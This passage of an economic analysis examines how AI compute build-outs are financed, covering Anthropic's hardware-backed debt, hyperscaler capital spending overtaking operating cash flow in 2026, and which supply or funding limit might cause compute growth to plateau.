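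Lenders may refuse if they doubt that the hardware will hold its value. Suppose the systems cost as much as the debt and lose value at the 1.4× annual trend, and Anthropic repays in equal yearly amounts at an average interest rate of 6%. After two years Anthropic would still owe 63% of the original sum, but the systems would be worth 51% of their price. The difference, about $4.3 billion, is close to the amount of the unbacked B notes. Investors in those notes are therefore relying more on Anthropic's continued payments than on what they could recover from the hardware.

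Five other companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of power for servers. That is $10.6 billion per gigawatt, about three quarters of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of everything except the computing hardware. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the sites and supply Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. TeraWulf still pays 7.75% interest on its debt, which suggests investors see risks that Google's promise doesn't remove, such as late construction.

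Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The evidence supports this for 2026, but less strongly for later years. If the 20-gigawatt plan of Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone were financed on the terms of the first deal, it would require up to about $690 billion of debt, with suppliers guaranteeing about $600 billion. Those guarantees are valuable only while the suppliers' finances are strong. Anthropic has also committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $278.5 billion for cloud services, whether or not it uses them, according to Second Order by TKN.

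A sponsored article on The Information's website is headlined "Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck", but the executives it quotes, from companies that rent out GPUs, don't quite agree. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that capital markets would always fund projects that have contracts with creditworthy customers. Charles Fisher of Lambda said the difficulty could be "more of a choreography problem", because sites take years to build and customers arrive much sooner. He also said that lenders underestimate how many customers these companies have and how long GPUs stay useful.

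These smaller companies' purchases are growing quickly, which suggests that lenders aren't holding them back. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and other businesses rose 195% in a year to $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Its sales to hyperscalers rose about 71%, to $60.1 billion.

### The hyperscalers run out of cash

For years, the hyperscalers paid for their data centres out of operating cash flow. But that cash flow has grown 23% a year while capital spending has grown 70%, and Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. That date shifts by about a quarter either way depending on the period used to fit the trends.

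As Epoch AI forecast, the five companies' capital spending exceeded their operating cash flow, at $556.9 billion against $542.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Ehsan, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, 2026). This had never happened in data going back to 2011. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending first exceeded cash flow in the second quarter. Oracle's spending had exceeded its cash flow before Epoch AI made its forecast. Amazon's, Alphabet's and Meta's had done so by the third quarter of 2026, but Microsoft's had not.

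| Company | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Meta's capital spending passed its operating cash flow a year earlier than its trend implied. Alphabet's did so three quarters early, with a deficit of $5.9 billion in the second quarter. A $5.2 billion European fine and a stock of TPUs for sale made Alphabet's third-quarter figure worse. The four companies' combined cash capital spending rose 108% in a year, while their operating cash flow rose 10%, according to a research note by the broker China Securities reported by CNFOL (2026, in Chinese). Their combined deficit was about $25 billion, or roughly an eighth of what they spent.

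They have covered the deficit easily so far. The five companies cut share buybacks by 83% in the first nine months. Alphabet announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, and in October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first in dollars since 2017. Meta has launched a $35 billion share sale, although it still held more than $82 billion in cash and securities. *The Crossover*, from the newsletter scenarica, cites a Bank of America count of $121 billion of bonds from the five companies in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and a Morgan Stanley projection of $570 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026.

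Shareholders have started to object. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the day after its results, their largest one-day drop since the company went public, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Meta's fell 7% after it raised the lower end of its spending forecast, as Phillips reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company could pay for its plans.

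If spending and cash flow both come to about $750 billion in 2026 and then keep growing at 70% and 23% a year, the five companies would need about $350 billion of outside money in 2027, $1 trillion in 2028 and $2.3 trillion in 2029. The 2027 figure is plausible. Fitzgerald thinks four of the companies will probably spend $1 trillion that year, and Yicai reports an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Arete Research projects a funding gap of $600 billion. But the 2029 figure is four times Morgan Stanley's projection for all AI-related bonds in 2026. Unless AI revenue grows faster than it has, money could become the binding limit for the hyperscalers around 2028 or 2029.

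S&P Global Ratings is more optimistic about those years. It expects the five hyperscalers and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. Recovering that soon would require either much faster revenue growth or slower spending growth, and slower spending growth would be a step towards the plateau.

### How the bottleneck moves

Dylan Patel expects the bottleneck to move from packaging to power, then to logic wafers and memory, and by 2028 or 2029 to EUV machines. Events so far fit this order. Packaging ran short in the winter of 2024–25, Nadella complained about power in late 2025, and memory had sold out by the end of that year. But the shortages overlapped. Microsoft's sites were still late in the third quarter of 2026, well into the memory shortage.

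The three ceilings should overlap because companies plan ahead. A cloud company with too little power orders fewer chips, and TSMC checks its customers' power supplies and finances before it builds factories. The binding limit is hard to name when the ceilings are this close, because a small delay in one input can make it the scarcest for a few months. In late 2026, physical capacity probably limits the leading buyers. Memory is probably the tightest input for the world as a whole, while powered sites are probably the tightest for several American companies.

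The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 describes investment as the main uncertainty up to 2030, which seems to conflict with Patel's sequence. Patel assumes demand will keep growing and asks which supplier will fall behind. The report considers whether companies will keep paying for the growth, which Patel's sequence doesn't address. His whole sequence could therefore be right until investors stop funding the growth, and no longer apply after that.

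### What each kind of plateau would look like

If limited chip factory output caused the plateau, customers would still want more compute. Rents and chip makers' margins would stay high, and new chips would go into service as soon as they arrived. Spending might even keep rising as buyers outbid one another, but the compute they got would grow only as fast as wafer output and chip designs allowed.

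If electricity caused the plateau, chip prices would fall relative to rents. Owners without powered sites would order fewer chips, so Nvidia would have to cut prices or production, but chips already running would still earn high rents. Companies would scrap old chips sooner to free power for more efficient ones, and the price of powered sites would rise. Microsoft's late deliveries would be an early sign of this, but chip prices have not started to fall.

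If customers stopped wanting more compute, rents would fall first, because owners can cut them immediately. Spending would fall more slowly, because companies have signed contracts years ahead. Google had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, about four and a half years of capital spending at its 2026 rate. Deliveries under such contracts would continue after demand weakened and push rents down further. Compute per dollar would improve quickly for a year or two as margins fell, and then at about its long-run rate.

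If investors caused the plateau, it would start with falling share prices and failed bond sales. Rents would stay high because customers would still want compute. Companies that could pay for their own sites, as Microsoft still can, would gain ground on those that borrow.

Scarcity in 2026 is poor evidence about which of these will happen, because scarcity depends on how fast demand is growing. Factories and power companies that cannot supply 2.5 times as much each year may easily supply 1.4 times as much, so the input that is scarcest now could become plentiful soon after spending stops rising.

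The chip shortage also makes it easier to borrow money for new compute. Lenders judge a borrower partly by what its hardware can earn, and a B200 that rents for four times its hourly cost looks like very good collateral. If new factories ended the shortage, rents would fall towards cost, older loans would look riskier, and lenders would probably lend less for the next generation of sites. Money could then become the binding limit.
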